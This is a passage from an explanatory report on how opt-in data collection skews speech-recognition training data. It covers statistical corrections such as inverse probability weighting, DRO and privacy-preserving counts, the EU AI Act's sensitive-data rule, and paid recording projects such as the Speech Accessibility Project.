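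The guarantee has two main conditions. Every kind of person must have some chance of being in the data, and among people who match on every trait that affects selection, those in the data must be like those outside it. The developer also has to identify those traits correctly. Liu and colleagues look for traits that, when used to reweight the data, reproduce the population's known averages.

They tested the method on 255,612 participants in All of Us, a large US health research programme, treating them as the population and simulating who got into the data. The bound was at or above the true loss, within a tiny tolerance, in 97% of tests, compared with 82% for the best alternative. It exceeded the true loss by 0.06 on average and by 0.17 at the 95th percentile. These figures are in log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. A model that gave every yes-or-no question a 50% chance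 would have a log loss of 0.69.

The researchers also tested the bound on real selection, treating patients from a single US hospital as the data and All of Us as the population. The bound came close to the true loss for predicting high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes. This is encouraging, but it covers only two tasks, and All of Us participants are volunteers too. The bound can be too low when samples are small or selection is very strong.

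If bad service makes people decline, the second condition is likely to fail. The volunteers' 30% would then be too low for the strong-accent half, and the bound could be too low as well. The method also works best with a small number of categories, such as diagnoses and insurance types, and would be hard to apply directly to raw audio.

### Getting evidence from people who decline

A developer can build a paid panel by drawing names at random from all its users, including those who declined to share data, and paying them to make some requests that people then transcribe. In the example, one request from each of 400 randomly chosen people would give an estimated error rate of about 20%, plus or minus 4 points. This would show that the volunteers' 15% is too low, using a fiftieth as many people as the test on 20,000 volunteers.

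Some people will refuse to join the panel too, but it doesn't need everyone to accept. If 60% of the better-served half and 50% of the worse-served half join, the panel's measured error rate is 19.1%. The payment may attract some groups more than others, as in the Facebook experiment, so the developer should set quotas or offer more to groups that rarely accept. People may also speak more carefully in a test than they do at home, which would make the recogniser look better than it is.

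A developer can also collect counts without content. For example, a phone could count how often its owner repeats a request, cancels one or switches to typing, and send only the total. *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024) describes how to protect people in such data by combining it into group totals or by using differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of random noise.

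In one simple version, each phone reports whether its owner had to repeat a request that day. The phone has a 50% chance of sending the true answer, and otherwise it sends a random yes or no. If 20% of people repeated a request, 35% of the reports will be yes. The developer subtracts the 25 points that come from random answers and doubles the rest to get back to 20%, without knowing whether any particular person's report is true. The margin of error is about 2 points with 10,000 phones and about 19 with 100, so the noise makes estimates for small groups the least accurate.

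These counts can cover nearly everyone, though some people who refused to share recordings may also object to being counted. They also measure behaviour rather than errors. Someone who gives up after one failure looks the same in the counts as someone whose request worked, and people don't repeat a request if they don't notice the mistake. A developer could use the panel to estimate how many errors each group usually encounters per repeated request.

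Proxies such as region let a developer compare groups without asking people about themselves, as Amazon did with ZIP codes. But a proxy can make the gap between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose the error rate is 30% for people who speak a certain dialect and 10% for everyone else. If dialect speakers make up 75% of some areas and 5% of the rest, the areas' error rates will be 25% and 11%, so a 20-point gap will look like 14. Bogen points out that a comparison by ZIP code can't directly show whether a system is biased against Black users, though it can still reveal a problem worth investigating. And if the developer has only volunteers' recordings, sorting them by region gives the error rate for volunteers in each region, not for people who shared nothing.

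### Should developers ask who their users are?

The main argument for collecting demographic data is that a developer can't see a gap between groups without knowing who belongs to each. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, describe a common cycle in which a company releases a system, individuals report shocking failures and the company hastily redesigns it. Less obvious discrimination can go unnoticed. They cite COVID-19 in the United States, where local and state records often left out patients' race, which obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino people were.

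Companies have reasons not to look for these errors. Legal teams often advise against collecting sensitive data unless the law requires it, and a company that discovers discrimination but has no plan to fix it may be easier to sue.

Collecting demographic data can hurt the people it is supposed to help. McCullough and Villeneuve, in *Participatory and Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines*, written for the non-profit Partnership on AI, warn that such data can leak or be used for another purpose. In one of their examples, the US government built a tool to guide programmes that reduce reoffending, then used it to inform prison transfers, with racially unequal results. Categories can also misdescribe people. A form that offers only "male" and "female" hides any problems that non-binary users have. If the company alone decides what counts as fair, it may overlook the harms that users care about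 most.

Choosing how to get the data involves a similar trade-off. According to Andrus and Villeneuve, asking people gives the most accurate answers but leaves the most gaps, because many won't reply. Paying others to label people from photos or text fills more gaps but is expensive and less accurate. Guessing with software is cheap and common but risks the most mistakes, and people may never learn that a company has classified them. McCullough and Villeneuve favour letting people describe themselves and asking for consent repeatedly, though they say their advice suits fixed systems better than ones that developers retrain after release.

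People who refuse to share recordings may also refuse to answer questions about themselves. This is another reason to use a panel, where the developer can question a few hundred paid participants instead of every user. For a speech recogniser, asking about a person's first language, accent or speech difficulty is probably more useful than asking about their race. Bogen argues that a lack of demographic data neither excuses developers from testing nor justifies careless collection, which seems right given how much developers could learn from a panel and anonymous counts.

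### The EU's rule on sensitive data

The EU AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or education, process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced that rule with Article 4a, which also covers providers of other AI systems and models, and organisations that use AI systems. This extension probably covers most voice assistants and chatbots. Article 4a has been in force since July 27, 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

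Sensitive data here means what EU law calls special categories of personal data. These include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not age, sex or region. A developer may process them for this purpose only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The processing is strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job.
- The developer limits re-use, replaces names with codes or similar, secures the data and controls who has access.
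- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The developer records why it needed the data.

For systems that aren't high-risk, the bias must also be likely to affect health and safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. The text adds "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", which would include a recogniser whose errors affect who supplies its next training data.

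Article 4a permits this testing but does not require it, so a company can still choose not to measure how well its chatbot serves different ethnic groups. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to check for bias, but according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the high-risk rules start on December 2, 2027 for many stand-alone systems and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

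The safeguards could also make testing harder. The ban on access by other parties may stop a developer from sharing sensitive data with an outside firm that runs its panel, and the deletion rule may make it difficult to follow the same people across several releases. EU data protection authorities had asked for tight limits in January 2026, according to the National Law Review. Article 4a also doesn't override a refusal to share recordings, because the developer still needs a legal basis under data protection law to use them. A separate reform may change that law. EU member states agreed their position on it in October 2026, according to netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus*, but it has not yet become law.

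## Can reweighting or a different training objective correct the skew?

Reweighting and a different training objective can each correct part of the skew. Reweighting gives each group its proper influence on training, if the developer knows enough about why people decline. Training for the worst case instead of the average can protect a badly served group even if the developer can't identify its members. But neither method adds recordings from people who declined, and reweighting can stop having any effect in a large neural network that trains for long enough.

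### Letting each volunteer stand for several users

Inverse probability weighting (IPW) weights each volunteer by one divided by the chance that someone like them consents. If that chance is 10%, each volunteer counts ten times, once for themselves and nine times for similar people who declined.

As before, let L be a user's loss and let R be 1 if the user shares data and 0 if not. Let X be the facts the developer has on record for everyone, such as region and phone model, and let p(X) be the chance that someone with those facts consents. The developer divides each volunteer's loss by p(X). Averaged over all users, with people who declined counting as zero, this gives:

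E[R × L / p(X)] = E[ E[R | X] × E[L | X] / p(X) ] = E[L]

The result is the average loss over all users, which is what the developer wanted to minimise. The first step requires the "missing at random" condition, which holds when, among people with the same facts on record, those who share and those who decline have the same average loss. In the second step, E[R | X] equals p(X), so the two cancel. This requires p(X) to be above zero for everyone, so every kind of person must have some chance of consenting.

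In the example with groups A and B, consent rates of 30% and 10% give weights of 3.3 and 10. The 240,000 volunteers from A then count as 800,000 people and the 20,000 from B as 200,000, which restores B's share to 20%. The same correction moves the setting in the pause example from 0.58 seconds back to 0.7.

Unequal weights make the data less informative, because the result depends more on a few people. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision:

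(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000,000² / (240,000 × 3.33² + 20,000 × 10²) ≈ 214,000

The developer's 260,000 volunteers provide the precision of about 214,000. That loss of precision is modest, but all of B's data still comes from the same 20,000 people. B's error stays about 33% higher than with an even draw if it depends only on B's own examples, as that example assumes.

Either condition can fail. Suppose, as earlier, that 12% of B's members with mild accents consent, but only 4% of those with strong accents. If the developer knows only who belongs to B, it gives every volunteer from B a weight of 10, so the 2,000 volunteers with strong accents represent 20,000 people instead of 50,000. The correct weights would be 8.3 for mild accents and 25 for strong ones.

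The second condition fails for people who have no way to consent. Nobody can turn on Apple's setting on a watch that someone set up for a family member, so no weight can make up for the missing recordings unless similar people contribute through other devices. When the consent rate is very low, one odd recording can distort the model, as with the weights in active learning.

### UK Biobank

Researchers could test reweighting on UK Biobank, a large collection of volunteers' health data, because they could compare the volunteers with a census. Between 2006 and 2010, UK Biobank invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 who lived near one of its 22 assessment centres, and 5.5% took part.

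Van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, compared 491,268 UK Biobank participants with 687,491 people of similar ages and locations from the 2011 census, which had a 95% response rate. They estimated each participant's chance of volunteering from ten characteristics, including education, housing, region and self-reported health, and their combinations. They then weighted each participant by the inverse of that chance.

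| | Census | UK Biobank | UK Biobank after weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In poor health | 9.3% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| Owns their home | 73.6% | 89.9% | 75.3% |
| Has a degree or equivalent | 27.8% | 33.6% | 29.0% |
| Retired | 24.9% | 34.1% | 25.0% |
| White | 88.8% | 94.6% | 89.3% |

The researchers also examined 21 relationships between pairs of characteristics, and volunteering had distorted all of them. For example, people born before 1950 were slightly less likely than younger people to report poor health in UK Biobank, but more likely to in the census. On average, weighting removed 87% of the distortion in relationships between yes-or-no characteristics and 78% in the others.

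These figures overstate how well the method works, because the researchers had used the same characteristics to build the weights. When they left out both characteristics in a pair and built the weights from the rest, about 69% of the distortion disappeared. This test is closer to an AI developer's situation, since the developer wants to correct for things it hasn't recorded. But the characteristics left out were still related to those that remained, as home ownership is to car ownership. Weights built from age and region may correct much less of the skew by accent.

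Weighting also reduced precision much more than in the example with A and B. After weighting, the data was on average only as informative as a representative sample of about 157,000 people, or 32% of the original number. Some volunteers counted far more than others. *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* used a health survey to build another set of UK Biobank weights. The largest was 50.01 and the smallest 0.02, so one person counted about 2,500 times as much as another.

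Unlike UK Biobank, an AI developer has an account record for every user, including those who decline. But these records may not include what drives consent. Van Alten and colleagues mention that their weights could miss personality, and weights for a voice assistant could similarly miss users' frustration with the assistant's mistakes.

### Two chances to be left out

In federated learning, which trains partly on users' own devices, a person who consents can still miss a round of training because their phone has a low battery or a poor connection. Morishita proposes a method, FedIPW, that separately estimates the chance that a person enrolls and the chance that they take part in a given round, then multiplies the two.

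Suppose half of all enrolled phones are available in each round. Someone in group B has a 10% chance of enrolling and a 5% chance of being in the round, so their weight is 20, the inverse of 5%. Someone in group A has a 15% chance of being in the round, so their weight is 6.7. A developer that corrected only for availability would give everybody a weight of 2, and group B would still make up 1 in 13 of the data.

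The chance that someone enrols and the chance that their phone takes part in a training round depend on different facts. People decide whether to enrol before the first round, so a phone's battery level during training can't explain that decision. If a developer puts all these facts into one model of who takes part, the model may pick up coincidental patterns and get the weights wrong.

FedIPW needs individual records for people who never enrolled. If the developer doesn't have them, Morishita suggests choosing weights that make the volunteers match known figures for all users, such as the share in each region and the share with each type of phone. This extends post-stratification to several traits at once. These weights correct only the part of the skew that those figures capture.

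Wrong weights leave an error that more training can't remove. Suppose the developer in the pause example believes that 15% of people who pause longer consent, when only 10% do. The developer gives them a weight of 6.7, so they count as 14% of users instead of 20%, and the setting comes out at 0.64 seconds instead of 0.7 no matter how many people consent. Morishita proves that, for a class of simple models, this lasting error is at most proportional to the square of the error in the weights. Halving the error in the weights cuts that limit by three-quarters.

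The only test used simulated users and a simple yes-or-no classifier. FedIPW performed almost as well as a version that knew everyone's true chance of taking part. Correcting only for availability worked worse as enrolment became more skewed. Matching totals closed much of the remaining gap when the totals were accurate, but became unreliable when the totals were noisy enough.

### When satisfaction decides who consents

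FedIPW assumes that recorded facts about users explain who consents. FLOSS, a method by Goetze and colleagues, fits the opt-in hypothesis more closely because it lets consent depend on how satisfied users are with the model. The developer asks users how satisfied they are, but those who decline to share their data may not answer. The method therefore also needs a shadow variable, a fact known for every user that is related to satisfaction but has no separate effect on consent. The researchers' example is a device's processing power.

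Suppose that 1,000 users have fast phones and 1,000 have slow ones, and that the assistant works better on fast phones. The developer knows how satisfied its volunteers are, but not how satisfied the other users are.

| | Fast phones | Slow phones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Satisfied volunteers | 240 | 150 |
| Dissatisfied volunteers | 20 | 50 |

Let s be the consent rate of satisfied users and d that of dissatisfied users. After weighting, the volunteers with each type of phone must add up to 1,000:

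240 / s + 20 / d = 1,000

150 / s + 50 / d = 1,000

The only solution is s = 30% and d = 10%. The 70 dissatisfied volunteers represent 700 users, so 35% of users are dissatisfied, compared with 15% of volunteers. Without the split by phone, the developer would have one equation with two unknowns, and many pairs of consent rates would fit.

This calculation works only if phone speed does not itself affect consent. Suppose people with slow phones are a fifth less likely to consent at every level of satisfaction, perhaps because they have less money and less trust in the company. Only 120 satisfied and 40 dissatisfied people with slow phones would then volunteer. The same equations would give consent rates of 36% and 6%, and the developer would conclude that half of its users were dissatisfied.

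Account records probably don't contain a good shadow variable. Phone speed, region and age are related to income or attitudes, which may affect consent directly. If the variable is only weakly related to satisfaction, the two equations are almost the same, and a few chance refusals can greatly change the answer.

A developer could create a better one by giving a random half of its users an improved model, as in the experiment suggested earlier. The improved model would still have to affect consent only through the satisfaction people report.

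Goetze and colleagues tested FLOSS in a simulation where its assumptions were true, and they call the results preliminary. As they added simulated users, the accuracy of a model trained with FLOSS approached that of a model trained on everybody's data. Without the correction, adding users didn't help.

### One noisy answer from people who decline

A developer could also ask people who refuse to share recordings for something much smaller. Chen, Hartmann and West (2022), in *Differentially Private Propensity Scores for Bias Correction*, propose a method called DiPPS that works in three steps:

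1. The developer sorts the volunteers' data into clusters of similar examples and sends the sorting program to the devices of people who declined.
2. Each device works out which cluster its owner's data fits best, adds random noise to the answer and sends back a single cluster label.
3. The developer estimates how common each cluster is among people who declined, and weights the volunteers to match.

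In group B, about 27% of the people who decline (48,000 of 180,000) have strong accents. Suppose the program sorts speech perfectly into mild and strong accents. With the privacy setting from the researchers' main tests, each phone would report the right cluster about 62% of the time, so about 44% of the reports would be "strong". As with the noisy counts described earlier, the developer can correct for the noise to recover the figure of about 27%. It can then give volunteers with strong accents a weight of about 25, which it couldn't calculate from B's total alone.

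Chen and colleagues tested the method on public data about web visits, credit card customers, food purchases and weather. They divided each dataset into people or places that shared their data and those that declined. For instance, they treated credit card customers who had missed payments as the ones who declined. In all seven tests, weighting brought the shared data closer to the data of those who declined, but it reduced the distance by only 4% to 35%. The noise accounted for much of the shortfall for food purchases, where the reduction was 35% with noise and would have been 92% without it.

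DiPPS assumes that, within a cluster, people who share and people who decline are alike. An accent that no volunteer has would not get its own cluster. The method also does not account for people who refuse to send even a noisy label, and they may be the most dissatisfied.

### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) doesn't require the developer to know who consents or why. It minimises the highest average loss that reweighting the examples could produce, within a limit, rather than the ordinary average loss. If the limit is loose enough to allow a weighting that counts only the members of a badly served group, this worst-case loss is at least as high as the group's loss. Reducing it therefore lowers the maximum loss the group can have, even if nobody knows who belongs to the group.

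Hashimoto and colleagues measure the size of a change by the average of (w − 1)², where w is how many times each example counts. They call the limit on this average the radius. They prove that a group's loss can't exceed the worst case if the radius is:

(1 / group's share of the data − 1)²

The radius is 16 for a group with 1 in 5 of the examples and 144 for one with 1 in 13. Opt-in collection therefore makes group B harder to protect, because the radius depends on the group's share of the data, not its share of users.

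This radius is larger than necessary. To count only B's members, the developer would count each of them 13 times and everyone else zero times. The average of (w − 1)² would be (1 × 12² + 12 × 1²) / 13 = 12, so a radius of 12 is enough. A larger radius lets training concentrate on fewer examples, and at 144 it can concentrate on the worst 0.7% of the data.

In practice, the developer picks a loss threshold and minimises the average of the squared amount by which each example's loss exceeds it. Examples below the threshold don't count. If training goes well, it stops improving the model for people who are already well served and improves it for the rest.

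DRO can reduce one group's loss while considerably raising the loss for others. In the pause example, ordinary training on the opt-in data gives a setting of 0.58 seconds. DRO with a radius of 12 gives 1 second, halfway between the two groups' ideal settings. The loss for people who pause longer falls from 0.85 to 0.25, but everyone else's rises from almost zero to 0.25. The average loss over all users is about 40% higher than with ordinary training. IPW with the right weights would give a setting of 0.7 seconds and lower the average loss instead.

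DRO has the advantage that its answer depends much less on the mix of volunteers. In the example where one group has the value −1 and the other +1, DRO with a large enough radius outputs 0 even if most of one group stops sharing, so the gap doesn't start to grow. Similarly, in Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation with a straight dividing line, DRO kept accuracy at about 80% for the group that ordinary training eventually failed.

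In the autocomplete experiment described earlier, African-American English made up between 10% and 90% of the training tweets, and the crowd workers also rated their satisfaction. DRO raised retention for that dialect by 15 percentage points and median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5. Retention and satisfaction both fell slightly for Standard American English.

Some of this improvement may be specific to the task. Judging by their comments, the workers valued help with slang more than help with common words, which they could easily type themselves. A method that concentrates on examples the model predicts poorly would do well under those conditions. The systems were also very simple, predicting each word only from the one before it.

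### High losses that don't come from bad service

A model can have a high loss on a clip because it serves the speaker badly or because the transcript is wrong. DRO without group labels can't distinguish the two. Suppose group B's clips make up 8% of the data and have a loss of 2, while wrongly transcribed clips make up 1% and have a loss of 5. With a threshold of 1, B's clips contribute 8% × (2 − 1)² = 0.08 to the quantity that DRO minimises, and the wrongly transcribed clips contribute 1% × (5 − 1)² = 0.16. The wrongly transcribed clips count twice as much in total, though there are an eighth as many of them.

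Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge this problem but do not solve it. It could be serious in speech recognition, because Amazon's results suggest that the group DRO is supposed to help may also have the least reliable transcripts.

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, have since developed the first efficient DRO method with a guarantee that holds when someone has corrupted a fraction of the training data. They treat corrupted training data and a change in the population as separate problems, and first estimate what the clean data would look like. Cutting the corrupted fraction to a quarter of its size halves their limit on the resulting error. But the guarantee covers only models built on a weighted sum of the inputs, such as logistic regression. The method also uses a different version of DRO, which considers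 small changes to the examples themselves instead of changes to their weights. Li and colleagues warn that versions that change the weights, which include Hashimoto's, can amplify the effect of bad data.

If the developer knows which group each example belongs to, it can use group DRO, which gives more weight to whichever group has the highest average loss. One bad transcript then has little influence, because the method compares whole groups. But average loss can be a misleading way to compare them. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in multilingual speech recognisers. These are commonly trained with CTC, which tends to give longer clips a higher loss even when the transcript is good. Spanish had many long clips, so group DRO gave it extra weight although it was among the languages the recogniser handled best.

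The researchers, including Hashimoto, changed group DRO in two ways. They compared languages on batches with about the same total length of audio, and they slowed the growth of a language's weight once that weight was large. For example, if two languages' losses stay at 2 and 1, ordinary group DRO eventually gives all the weight to the first. At one of the settings they tried, the new method would settle at weights of 70% and 30%.

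They tested it by further training two existing speech models on five sets of languages. The error rate for the worst language fell in every set, by up to 47.1%, and the average error rate over all languages fell by up to 32.9%. This is the most encouraging evidence for DRO in speech, since the worst-served language gained without the average getting worse. But the test grouped recordings by language, which is easier to label than accent, and each source of recordings in a language had between one and nine hours of training data. The developer still needs recordings from the worst-served group, and someone has to define the groups.

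### Networks that can fit everything

A more basic objection applies to weighting in general. Weights determine which mistakes training penalizes most, so they matter when a model has to make some mistakes. A large neural network can often fit every training example, including the rare ones, leaving no mistakes to trade off.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many new images a network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had almost disappeared. On a typical image, 82% of the differently weighted networks gave the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021),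 in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained this fading mathematically. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that weights matter mainly early in training.

DRO has a similar weakness. Once a network's loss is close to zero on every training example, the training loss no longer shows which groups are badly served, even if the network still makes many errors on new recordings from some groups.

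Weights are meant to correct a model's compromise between groups, and a network that fits everybody's data arguably doesn't make one. Its predictions on new data can still be skewed, though. When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the training images of one animal, the network labelled more new images as the other animal, and weighting didn't restore the balance.

Discarding examples did change the final network, so a developer could bring group B's share back to 20% by dropping recordings from 160,000 of group A's 240,000 people. But under the same power law as before, A's error would rise by about 39% and B's wouldn't fall.

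Another reply is that developers often stop training long before the effect of the weights fades. Byrd and Lipton point out that people usually fine-tune BERT, a language model, for three or four passes through the data, while the effect of extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle. They also found that penalising large internal numbers in the network preserved some of the effect, but that randomly switching off parts of the network during training, another common safeguard, did not.

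*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains why weights help at the start of training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a network on four handwritten digits, with 100 images each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Without weights, the network could distinguish the two common digits by step 40 but needed until step 183 to distinguish the two rare ones. With weights, it had improved evenly on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the network learns to distinguish the rare classes last, and the delay grows with the imbalance. Weighting by the square root of the imbalance removes most of the delay, but the weighted and unweighted versions eventually reach the same result.

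A developer can also keep most of a trained network fixed and retrain only its last layer, which has too few adjustable numbers to fit everything. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that weights then keep working but have to be larger than usual. They consider a classifier with a common class and a rare one, and look for the weight on the rare class that gives both the same error rate. The usual choice is the ratio of the classes' sizes. Under their simplified assumptions, the right weight is:

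ratio + (ratio − 1) × δ / (2 × rare class's share − δ)

Here δ is the number of inputs to the last layer divided by the number of training examples. Suppose the rare class makes up 1 in 13 examples, so the ratio of common to rare examples is 12, and the last layer has 500 inputs. With 260,000 examples, the right weight is still about 12. With 5,000, it rises to about 32. With 3,000, δ is more than twice the rare class's share, and no weight is large enough to make the two classes' error rates equal. In experiments with photographs of faces and vehicles, smaller training sets also needed larger weights. These results concern rare answers rather than rare speakers, but Stromberg and colleagues say that their framework also covers weights on groups. If so, weighting would help least when a group has contributed very little data.

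## Can the way data is collected correct the skew?

Changing how developers collect data can correct part of the skew, and unlike reweighting, it can add recordings from people who would otherwise be missing. When researchers paid people with speech disorders to record themselves, the recordings helped developers cut recognition errors on such speech by about half. But the project probably still missed many of the people whose speech is hardest to understand. Most ways of getting more people to share also weaken privacy or consent to some degree.

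### The Speech Accessibility Project

The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign runs the Speech Accessibility Project with support from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It recruits adults who have Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a disease of the nerves that control movement), or who have had a stroke. Participants read sentences aloud and answer questions such as "What are your hobbies?" They receive $60 in gift codes after every 200 recordings, up to $180, and a caregiver who helps can receive up to $90, according to the project's *Frequently asked questions*. The full 600 recordings take about seven hours, according to Lingraphica's *Share Your Voice with the Speech Accessibility Project*, so participants earn roughly $26 an hour.

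In the Speech Accessibility Project, a mentor explains the consent form to each participant and helps them make the recordings. Six speech clinicians mentored the participants with Parkinson's disease, and *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Speakers with Parkinson’s disease* (Ramig, Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues, 2025) calls them key to obtaining the data. Graduate students guided people with Down syndrome and their caregivers through sign-up (Speech Accessibility Project, 2023). An opt-in setting on a phone offers no such help to someone who finds the question confusing or the phone hard to use. The project reports that about 2,000 people had contributed by the end of September 2025.

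In 2025, the project held a challenge to test how much its recordings could improve speech recognition. The data comprised 415 hours of speech from 524 people, 369 of whom supplied the training recordings. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best public recogniser, which hadn't been trained on this data, got 17.82% of words wrong on the final test. The winning team's system got 8.11% wrong, and a score for how well transcripts preserved the speaker's meaning rose from 76% to 88%, even though all the test speakers and sentences were new to the system. But 10 of the 22 teams failed to beat the public recogniser's word error rate, so having the recordings didn't guarantee an improvement.

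Nearly three-quarters of the training speech came from people with Parkinson's disease, yet errors fell further for people with ALS. The five best systems cut the word error rate from about 17% to 10% for Parkinson's disease and from 17% to 7% for ALS. This fits the idea that a group can benefit from other people's recordings, although Zheng and colleagues suggest that the ALS speakers in this test may have varied less.

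### The 2026 challenge

The second challenge uses a larger set of recordings with a more even mix of conditions|

 than the first. Its organisers had not released the final results when Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, described their entry in November. They trained on about 950 hours from more than 1,100 people. On the first of two hidden tests, their best system got 7.81% of characters wrong, compared with 15.26% for the official baseline. Its word error rate was 11.69%, which looks worse than the 8.11% in 2025, but the tests aren't comparable. Only 13 of the 193 people in the new tests have Parkinson's disease, whereas such speakers supplied about three-quarters of the test speech in 2025.

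Nguyen and colleagues also compared the same recogniser before and after training on the project's recordings. Its character error rate fell from 12.2% to 6.1% on 41 people who were not in the training data, so most of the improvement came from the additional training rather than a better starting model. They then grouped 124 new speakers by how badly Whisper, a different recogniser, transcribed their speech. This table covers only sentences that were not in the training data.

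| Characters Whisper got wrong | Error rate before training | Error rate after training | Errors removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 5% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 5% to 15% | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 15% to 30% | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

The worst-served speakers gained the most, so the gap narrowed. But the recogniser still got almost a third of their characters wrong. If the test had included sentences from the training data, that figure would have been about 16%, and a developer might have thought the recogniser made half as many errors as it did.

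Collecting enough data for a small group may therefore cost less than matching the group's share of users would. In the example with groups A and B, restoring B to 20% of the data would take 40,000 more people from B. At $180 each, that would cost $7.2 million. The 2025 challenge produced a large improvement with training recordings from 369 people, because the teams started from strong recognisers. Careful human transcripts may also have helped, since Amazon's oversampling relied on machine transcripts and cut errors by only 5%. However, neither challenge scored systems on ordinary speech, so the improved models might have become worse for other users.

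### Whom the project still misses

The project's speakers are volunteers too. To get recordings from 400 people with Parkinson's disease, Ramig and colleagues screened 1,388. They report that 72% dropped out or failed the screening, compared with 60% in earlier work with people whose speech was less impaired. Some failed because their speech wasn't impaired enough, so the 72% isn't a refusal rate. But the screeners also turned away people without suitable technology and people whose cognitive or motor difficulties were too severe.

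Lingraphica says that, to take part, people who have had a stroke must be able to follow basic instructions, read or repeat simple sentences, and get online. These conditions make the recordings usable, but they exclude some people who might benefit most from a recogniser that worked for them. The project also excludes residents of Illinois, Texas and Washington because of those states' privacy laws. It plans to recruit people who stutter and people who are deaf or hard of hearing, but had not started when it reported its 2,000 participants.

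### Howard University and Google

Project Elevate Black Voices, a partnership between Howard University and Google, collected 600 hours of African American English from more than 530 people in 32 states. Participants answered questions over three weeks and received up to $599 each, according to Washingtonian's *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech* (2025). Paying everyone the maximum would cost only about $320,000, not counting staff and transcription.

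The organisers recruited people at events in several cities, where local Black panellists discussed technology and took questions about privacy. Howard University reports that existing speech data contains little natural African American English, because many Black users change how they speak to voice products. An opt-out default wouldn't solve this, since it would mostly collect more altered speech.

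Howard owns the recordings and controls who can license them, as *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices* (Heldreth, 2023) announced at the start. Google can use the recordings to improve its products, but access for others was initially limited to researchers at historically Black colleges and universities.

Neither partner has announced a measured improvement from these recordings. In *ASR Benchmarking for AAVE*, Akomoize, Aryal and Washington (2026) report that training on more than 200 hours of African American speech is lowering error rates, but they give no figures and don't say whether the speech comes from the Google partnership.

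An earlier Google experiment suggests that better data could narrow the accuracy gap between dialects. In *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification*, researchers used a dialect classifier and rough location to find 8.4 million suitable voice queries among those Google already had. Training on them lowered the word error rate for African American English from 6.5% to 6.0%, while the rate for mainstream American English stayed at 5.2%. But the classifier also chose the test recordings, so the result may not apply to speakers whose dialect it missed.

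The new collection also has gaps. Gloria Washington, one of its leaders, told The Hilltop, Howard's student newspaper, "We didn't get everything." The team is setting up a consortium to collect more speech, including from states with smaller Black populations.

### Changing who agrees

Most developers can't hold events or assign a mentor to every user, but they can change what they ask and what they offer. The choice of default has the largest measured effect, as the Australian vaccination trial showed.

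Payment brings in people who wouldn't otherwise contribute, but offering everyone the same amount can skew who takes part, as it did in the Facebook data experiment. The Illinois and Howard projects avoided some of this problem by choosing whom to recruit before offering money.

A clearer explanation could help people who misunderstand the question or distrust the company. Andrus and Villeneuve note that many people won't share sensitive traits unless they have enough incentive or believe in the purpose. In the Atlanta survey of speakers of under-represented dialects, most people who hadn't agreed to contribute said they might if they knew more. Howard's events gave people a chance to ask questions, but there was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much the discussions raised participation.

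Developers can also give people a direct benefit from sharing. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary training provides a small one. On new sentences, it removed about 46% of errors for people whose other recordings were in the training data and about 35% for people who had contributed nothing. Some of that difference may come from recordings made in the same sessions. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on contributing, which is good for people who decline but gives them little reason to start sharing.

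### Systems that reward people for sharing

Joren, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory Personalization in Classification*, propose a way to make the benefit explicit. They study models that ask for facts such as age, sex or HIV status in order to tailor a prediction. A participatory system lets people decline and must meet two conditions for each group:

expected error after reporting a fact < expected error without reporting it

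expected error after reporting nothing ≤ expected error of a generic model

The generic model is one that developers trained without those facts. In the researchers' example, a model gives a yes-or-no prediction for 101 people.

| Group | People | Errors by the generic model | Errors if everyone must report age and sex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Younger women | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 25 | 25 | 0 |
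| Older women | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Younger men | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 101 | 50 | 24 |

Requiring everyone to report halves the model's total errors but makes it wrong about every older woman. If people can choose whether to report, and know how reporting would affect the model's predictions about them, only younger women and older men report, and the errors disappear.

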